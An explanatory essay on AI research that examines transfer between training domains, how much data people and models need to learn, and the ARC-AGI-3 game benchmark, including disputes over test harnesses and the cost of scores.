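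They also looked at gradients, the directions in which training steps change the model's parameters. If two domains have similar gradients, a step that helps one should help the other. The gradients for mathematics and code had little in common with those for other domains and sometimes pointed the opposite way. The researchers again attribute this to pretraining. They argue that a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics only sharpens a strong skill when it trains on more. This is compatible with the first explanation, because a domain can benefit easily from training on others even if training on it does little for them. It doesn't settle the dispute over simulation, where the studies used models of different sizes with different starting scores.

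None of these studies measured how much of the pretraining data came from each domain. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of this coverage from that of overlapping knowledge or training dynamics. Coverage is also hard to separate from difficulty, since performance improved less on AIME problems, which are also mathematics. A proper test would vary the pretraining data and keep everything else fixed.

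Training in one domain can help or harm performance in another depending on the training method, so a simple rule about domains seems less likely. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics in two ways. Its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning, but fell to 21.9% when it instead learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

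The paper's measure, the Transferability Index, divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. It is less informative than the transfer ratio because a low starting score inflates relative gains. In the reinforcement learning run, one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total relative gain on other reasoning tasks.

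In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. A transfer ratio measured with one model and training set therefore may not hold for others, even between the same two subjects. The difference could come from pretraining, or from instruction tuning, which only the Gemma model had been through.

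They propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses, making those that work on the training problems more likely on all problems. Performance on another task then improves if the task needs those strategies and falls if it needs ones that training has made rarer. After mathematics training, the average number of distinct strategies in 16 answers to the same question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. The proposal would explain why training sometimes helps and sometimes hurts performance on other tasks, without assuming a general reasoning ability that rises or falls as a whole.

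*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also from October, reports a similarly mixed result. Training in learning mathematics from textbooks improved reasoning with knowledge from other fields by 4.5 points, but every trained version did worse than the original model at carrying out procedures.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse commands (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). The team built it from a small version of Google's Gemini model and trained it on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning. They tested it in two games kept out of this training. These were ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft.

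SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both Minecraft and ASKA. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching beginner level but warns against a direct comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the basics within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

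These scores don't show how much SIMA 2 gained from its training games, because it differs from SIMA 1 both in its training and in having Gemini at its core. Without game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so general pretraining alone is clearly not enough. But the team measured this in the training games rather than the two new ones.

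Another experiment is closer to a real transfer test. After SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by the model Genie 3, its scores rose on most tasks in natural landscapes. A Gemini model graded the attempts, so the result depends on how accurately it graded them.

Game training also reduced performance on other kinds of problems. SIMA 2's scores were lower than the original Gemini model's by a relative 8% on code, 15% on AIME and 20% on GPQA. The team calls this a minor regression, but the GPQA drop seems too large for that description.

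### What counts as a new task

It is hard to say how new these games were to SIMA 2. The internet is full of material about Minecraft, and the team chose it partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use what Gemini had learned from its training data. ASKA only came out in 2024, but it involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, much like the training games. Nearly every test of transfer has this problem. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its data may include something similar to almost any task, and outsiders usually can't inspect that data.

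The problems Stojanovski and colleagues generated with programs partly answer the objection, because models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, though they may still have seen that type of problem before. The grids also help. The copies they compare have the same pretraining, so they show that the added training caused a gain, but not whether it taught a new skill or brought out an existing one.

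Researchers investigate this by letting a model try each problem many times. If the original model already solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, training may only have made an existing solution more frequent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues usually found that trained models did better than the original on one attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024, especially in mathematics. An exception was BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Mathematics training raised its success there from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024, though the original model might have solved the additional problems with more attempts.

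Another possible reply is that combining known parts in new ways is the ability people want. Most problems at work require this, and few require an idea with no precedent. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives the example of the agent applying what it learned about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. The strategy study has a clearer case. On one programming question, all 16 of the original Qwen model's answers compared every pair of items. After mathematics training, 11 of 16 used binary search, a standard method that repeatedly halves the search range. The model had already used binary search on other questions before the training, but applying it here was a real improvement.

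Knowing the parts of a problem doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. In the game Countdown, a player does arithmetic with a given set of numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. After training on competition mathematics, the base model tested by Li and colleagues solved 0.04% of these problems, partly because it struggled to use each number exactly once. After training on Countdown itself, it solved 76.6%. Countdown's arithmetic is far easier than competition mathematics, so a tester who knew only the model's mathematics scores would have badly overestimated how well it would do at Countdown.

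## Sample efficiency: how much data people and machines need

When little transfers to a new task, as with Countdown, the learner has to practise the task itself, and its sample efficiency determines how much practice it needs.

People use "sample efficiency" for two quantities that are easy to confuse. Lifetime data is everything a learner has taken in since birth or, for a model, since the start of pretraining. Marginal data is the extra experience that a learner with prior experience needs for one new skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but those hours are marginal data because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Comparing those 20 hours with all the data behind a self-driving car therefore compares a person's marginal data with a machine's lifetime data.

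### A lifetime of words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He assumes about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years with 16 waking hours a day. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up hearing little speech and doesn't read may have met only 30 million words, while a keen reader may have met 400 million. The model figures below come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

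| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with Patel's adult |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 0.15 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 1 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Patel says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap between them and people close to a million-fold, which would imply about 200 trillion tokens. The exact ratio hardly matters, because even the most avid reader takes in less than a ten-thousandth as much text as these models.

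The gap in marginal data is harder to measure, but Patel argues that it is also large. An educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring rules. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. However, the LessWrong author points out that a frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Both observations seem right. In-context learning needs little data but is temporary, and storing a demanding skill in the model's parameters takes much more.

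Patel also claims that the teenager used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's cars, even counting all 16 years of earlier life. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles driven with Tesla's supervised system would take about 3,600 times as long, which is within Patel's range, but the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven themselves on public roads would take only about 70 times as long. Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, and neither company's road total shows how many miles its system needed to learn to drive.

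### Learning from a child's share of text

BabyLM is a yearly competition, now in its fourth round, to train the best language model on about as much text as a person learns language from. Entrants may use 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small, and may go through the text at most ten times.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but fell well short of both it and people on broader tests of language understanding. Progress from year to year was slow. The winner of the Strict prize for language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 of a baseline built on the previous year's winning design. The Strict-Small winner, trained by hiding the words that were hardest for it to predict, scored 58.3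 against a baseline of 57.3.

An AI system was leading Strict-Small on 8 September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system, Qiushi Engine, carried out the research autonomously and scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The overall score averages nine measures with different scales, so the separate scores are more informative. Across the ten entries compared in that paper, accuracy on grammar ranged from 67% to 73%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on everyday physical judgements ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Even with 100 million words of training text, the best Strict score on a test of elementary world knowledge was only about 10 points above the roughly 50 that guessing gives, at 59.54 when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out.

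The amount of text a person encounters is therefore enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar but very little about how the world works. After the first round, the organisers similarly concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from this much text, though not yet in a way a child plausibly could (Wilcox et al., 2025).

The word limit can also leave out data that a model benefits from indirectly. Edman and Fraser's (2026) *Qwenfant* led the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. They trained it partly on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Qwenfant stayed within the limit, but the large model had learned to summarise and translate from far more text than BabyLM allows.

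BabyLM also shows how lifetime and marginal data are connected. A language model apparently has to be trained on a lot of text before it can learn anything new from a small amount of data. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models through prompts alone, which would have taken less compute than further training, but the models had seen too little text to learn reliably in context. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

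A large amount of training data isn't enough either. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens filtered to match the American elementary-school curriculum. Neither examples in the prompt nor later reinforcement learning meaningfully improved performance on problems beyond that curriculum.

### Whether a bigger model would close the gap

Larger models usually learn more from each token, so the human brain's size might explain why people need less data than models do. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Claude Mythos, one of the largest models, is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger.

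A formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of language models makes it possible to check this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The term with A is the loss due to limited model size, and the term with B is the loss due to limited data.

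The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same cost. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%. The size term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. At the optimum these changes cancel, so

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, and the data term alone can be as large as both were before. The model then reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, where

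B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need only about 8.5 times less data. A model 15 times larger, like the brain in the rough comparison above, would need about 4.2 times less.

Patel rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. If both exponents were 0.35, the limit would be about 7. They would have to be as low as 0.1 for the limit to reach 1,000, so enlarging today's models can't account for a gap of 100,000.

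But the limit applies only to models that start at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. If the size term were three times the data term, the limit would be 4^(1/0.28), or about 140. Self-driving cars may be an extreme case. According to the LessWrong essay, Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. A model this small may need a lot of driving data largely because of its size, although the formula's constants come from language models and may not hold for driving.

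The formula also assumes ordinary training on fresh text. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on the same amount of fresh text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain from an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Nobody has shown that such gains would multiply to anything like a factor of 100,000, but the derivation doesn't rule it out.

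A more basic problem is that loss measures next-token prediction, and even the language models of 2022 were better at that than people. A person who has encountered 200 million words has developed a different set of abilities without matching a frontier model's loss, and we can't use the formula to estimate how much data those abilities require.

### What learners already know

The LessWrong author thinks that most of the gap disappears in fair comparisons, and that what a learner already knows matters more than how it learns. In statistics, a prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data. A learner with good priors needs only a few examples to choose between the remaining possibilities.

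Much of people's speed at new games comes from what they already know. The best evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the cues people rely on in a simple platform game, for example by turning meaningful objects into plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a character could stand on. When the main visual cues were masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and many resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of these cues hardly affected a reinforcement learning agent in a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. But the players still had a general understanding of space and cause, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a person without any prior knowledge would learn.

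Some priors may be innate. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with a basic understanding of objects and other agents. Patel doubts that evolution can replace trillions of tokens of pretraining, because the genome is far too small to store a frontier model's parameters. The genome could still specify good learning rules and drives such as curiosity, and the LessWrong author agrees that these probably help.

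Developers can try to install priors artificially. The essay describes a study in which models were first trained on cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared a model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Beinborn, 2026) are less encouraging. Training first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata lowered the later loss on language, but it was less efficient than training on extra language data and didn't reliably improve scores on language tests.

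### The evidence from blind and deafblind people

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which a word count does not include. The LessWrong post estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits once compressed, so by this measure the lifetime gap is reversed and the child has received about 15 times as much information.

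Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that deafblind people and people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If so, people's intelligence can't come from the huge amount of visual data they take in. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

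This is a strong objection, but how strong depends on how much information the other senses carry. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. A blind child would then receive less than a sixth as much information as the text corpus contains. The LessWrong author guesses that the other senses roughly double the total, which would give a blind child about 15 times as much as the corpus contains. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites a study of blind or deafblind people's abilities. Such people also learn through touch, movement and conversation, which a model trained only on text lacks. The evidence counts against explaining human efficiency by the volume of visual data, but innate priors and physical interaction remain possible explanations.

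### Replay and imagination

The essay's other main reply is that some machines already learn quickly from little experience. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari video games from scratch, gets 100,000 steps in each game under the Atari 100k rules, or about two hours of play. It uses these steps to learn a model of the game. Before each move, it tries a few candidate actions in that model, spending more simulated steps on the promising ones. It also revisits old play with its improved model to find better training targets.

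On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 over 26 games. A few very large wins raised its mean to 2.43. It beat the human score in 15 of the games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000, compared with the human score of 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored 100, compared with nearly 70,000. It did badly mostly in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore systematically, where people have an advantage because they can guess what a key or a ladder is for.

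Byrnes objects to measuring sample efficiency by real games alone. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person barely pays attention to the outside world while replaying a memory or imagining a chess game, so imagination takes time away from real experience instead of adding to it.

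The right count depends on its purpose. Someone training a robot that breaks when it falls should count real attempts, and Byrnes accepts that replay is useful in that case. But to judge whether the brain has a better learning method, we should count the imagined games too, which makes EfficientZero's sample efficiency look much less human.

Byrnes also proposes a fairer version of the driving comparison, in which a general learning program gets 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. No existing program would then be able to drive like a person, so Byrnes thinks an important algorithm is missing. The LessWrong author agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to resemble current methods. He or she gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

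They also disagree about computing power, and nobody has built a system that would settle the question. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch could take as little as "one consumer gaming GPU". The LessWrong author expects most gains in sample efficiency to require more computation, as replay and imagination do.

### Learning in the prompt, then storing the lesson

Language models can also need less real experience if they learn in context first. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same task several times with the record of earlier attempts in the prompt, and this worked well.

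They used a method called experience distillation to make the improvement last without the record. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads a condensed record of all the attempts. The program then takes the teacher back through the recorded history, and at each point the teacher writes down what it would do next. Nobody carries out these decisions, so this step needs no further real experience. A second copy, the student, trains to make the same decisions without the condensed record.

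| | 749 software tasks solved | Average score on 6 text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| With the experience in its prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| After training directly on the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| After experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

On the software tasks, having the experience in the prompt raised the score from 5.3 to 76.4. Distillation raised it to 51.4, keeping about 65% of the gain. Distillation used 9.6 times fewer environment samples than reinforcement learning on the software tasks and 57.2 times fewer on the games, and outperformed it on both.

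One sample here is a whole attempt, which can involve many steps. The comparison also counts every sample in the reinforcement learning run, even if the best score came earlier, so the ratios may be somewhat too high. Using less real experience also took more computation, because the teacher generated up to 2.79 times as much text as the original record contained.

A bigger limitation is that the agents were scored on tasks they had practised. On 494 new software tasks, the success rate nearly doubled, but only from 4.6% to 8.8%, so most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the practised tasks. All these figures also count only the data used after pretraining.

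Imagined play was less useful in the text adventure Detective than in Atari. Gou and colleagues also let the teacher play on for up to 100 moves while a language model generated the game's responses. This preserved only 19% of the gain, compared with 87% when the teacher chose a single move at each recorded point. Errors in the generated responses build up over a long imagined game, so imagined play reduces the need for real experience only if the world model is accurate enough.

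### Sharing the cost of training

Poor sample efficiency may matter less for machines than it would for people. A person could not read all the public code on GitHub in a working life, and can do only one job at a time. A company trains a model once and runs many copies of it, so, as Patel notes, the training can be spread over billions of sessions. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens spread over a billion sessions comes to 40,000 tokens per session, while a person's 200 million tokens produce one worker.

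The same reasoning applies to additional data. Hiring hundreds of experts to teach one student to format documents would be expensive, but the expense is small if they teach a model that then formats documents for millions of customers. The LessWrong author thinks that even if models always needed a hundred times as much data as people, this wouldn't prevent rapid automation, because each extra copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it.

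Sharing works best for common tasks and for tasks where data is easy to collect. It helps much less when a job keeps involving situations that few others face, such as faults in one company's old software, or when real practice is slow and expensive, as with robot demonstrations. In such jobs, a worker who learns from two examples can still be cheaper than a model that needs two thousand, unless the model can learn what it needs from its prompt. Patel considers software engineering one of these jobs and would bet that overall demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

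## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, considers a learner that needs two examples more intelligent than one that needs two thousand, provided they started with the same knowledge and end up equally skilled. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition uses four main quantities. Skill is how well the system does a task, and priors are what it knows before it starts. Experience is the information it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what it practised. In simplified form,

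intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

If two programs reach the same level at a new game, one with 10 units of priors and experience and the other with 100, then by Chollet's definition the first is ten times as intelligent on that game. Chollet measures these units by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. No general method can calculate those lengths, so a benchmark can only approximate the definition, by using tasks that require little prior knowledge and allow little practice.

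### How models overtook ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 together with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

Scores rose slowly at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of 913 teams in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, and the breakthrough that year was continuing to train the model during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The preview version scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis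 (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. The winner of that year's contest solved 24% of them. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

Better reasoning explains part of this rise. ARC Prize believes practice also explains some of it, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only grids of numbers but called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but doesn't show how much they helped. By Chollet's definition, a rise in score due to extra practice is not a sign of greater intelligence.

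### What the player has to work out

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the goal.

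In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover this by trying the keys, realise that the small picture in the corner is the target, and plan a sequence of turns and pours that reproduces it. In ls20, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol in several ways before bringing it to a matching object.

To rule out lucky guessing, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the introductory ones. They also tested whether a single program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

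Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

### How people did

ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They played for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of those people completed every level.

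This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimated score of 48% for an average tester on the public games.

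### How the score works

The score measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to complete a level it has never seen. For each level,

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. If the model takes 20, the score is 25%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median, so a model that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

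Squaring the ratio penalises players that try everything, a strategy that caused problems in a 2025 trial contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise acted largely at random. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that completes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. A model that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, so the percentage is not the share of games a model can solve.

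The original baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players, a much stricter standard than "human level" suggests. If that player needed 30 actions and a more typical one needed 45, the typical player would score only 44%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted that beating the baseline earned no extra credit. Because each level's score was capped at 100%, a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize later found that luck could affect the baseline, because in at least one game an early blind choice could put the lowest action count out of reach.

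In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum level score to 115%. These changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they don't explain the large gains that followed. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels, where many had already dropped out, it represents a fairly capable player.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

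The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own, and the provider's harness uses the model developer's memory features.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at launch | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
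| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it is presumably Anthropic's, since the standard score is so much lower.

The early models often identified what an action did without inferring how the game worked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth step, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint. Knowledge from training could also mislead the models, a problem called negative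 transfer. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on a theory about a ball and paddle.

Astra did not have this problem. With OpenAI's harness and the highest reasoning setting, it outperformed the median tester on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models began finishing the games.

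The count leaves out any thinking between actions, so Byrnes's objection to EfficientZero's imagined games applies here too. A model can use a lot of computation to avoid a few real moves. Astra's result shows that it needs very little new experience with this kind of game, but Chollet's definition also counts what a model learned in pretraining.

The results also suggest that learning by interacting is partly separate from solving fixed puzzles. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but far higher on ARC-AGI-3, at 72.4%. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although Sonnet may have had a more helpful harness. The harness probably doesn't explain the whole gap on ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% even with OpenAI's preferred settings and on the easier public games.

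### The notes Astra wrote

Astra made good use of the notes that the standard harness let it keep. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps of its plan remained. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Another lists, in order, three changes to make to a game's coloured mechanisms.

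Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes stood out for their precision and information density.

In another set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. This is close to how a scientist would work. Astra's results in this set-up can't be fairly compared with those of the human testers, who had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

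The notes are good evidence that Astra can build an explicit world model of an unfamiliar game, but they don't explain its near-perfect scores. Astra earned those with OpenAI's harness, which preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so outsiders can see much less of how it played.

### Whose ability is it?

In March, ARC Prize said it would use no harness for official scores, because a truly general system shouldn't need help designed for the task. A score achieved with such help partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed it. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had developed it using a few of the public games, and the strategies they built in evidently worked for only some games.

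OpenAI objected in July that ARC Prize's set-up was also far from neutral. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 full screens.

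OpenAI ran the same model with two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, and people would also do badly if they couldn't.

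The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet then distinguished between fair and unfair harnesses. He considers a harness unfair if someone built it to solve the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it, but considers general settings that every customer can use fair. This seems the right place to draw the line, since a model's memory of its earlier reasoning is part of the system being tested, unlike a strategy supplied by a person. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

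Astra's scores at different reasoning settings help to show what the gap between the harnesses measures:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's harness, Astra solved almost everything regardless of how much it reasoned, so the model itself does seem able to work out the games. With the standard harness, it also had to decide what to write down and then rebuild its understanding from those notes, and more reasoning mostly helped. The gap between the two harnesses is over 60 points even with reasoning set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gap probably comes from how the harnesses handle a long history.

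The harness doesn't account for all the progress between July and September, because Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with either setup. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

But the harness affects which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the providers' own harnesses. For a company choosing a product, the results from the providers' harnesses are probably more useful, since those harnesses are closer to what it would use. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though it also tests how well they take notes.

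### What it costs

ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, 27 times as much. Testers succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games, and at that rate ARC Prize paid roughly $35 per finished game, including the bonus. Astra therefore cost about ten times as much for each game it solved. The real difference may be smaller, since the semi-private games are harder for people too.

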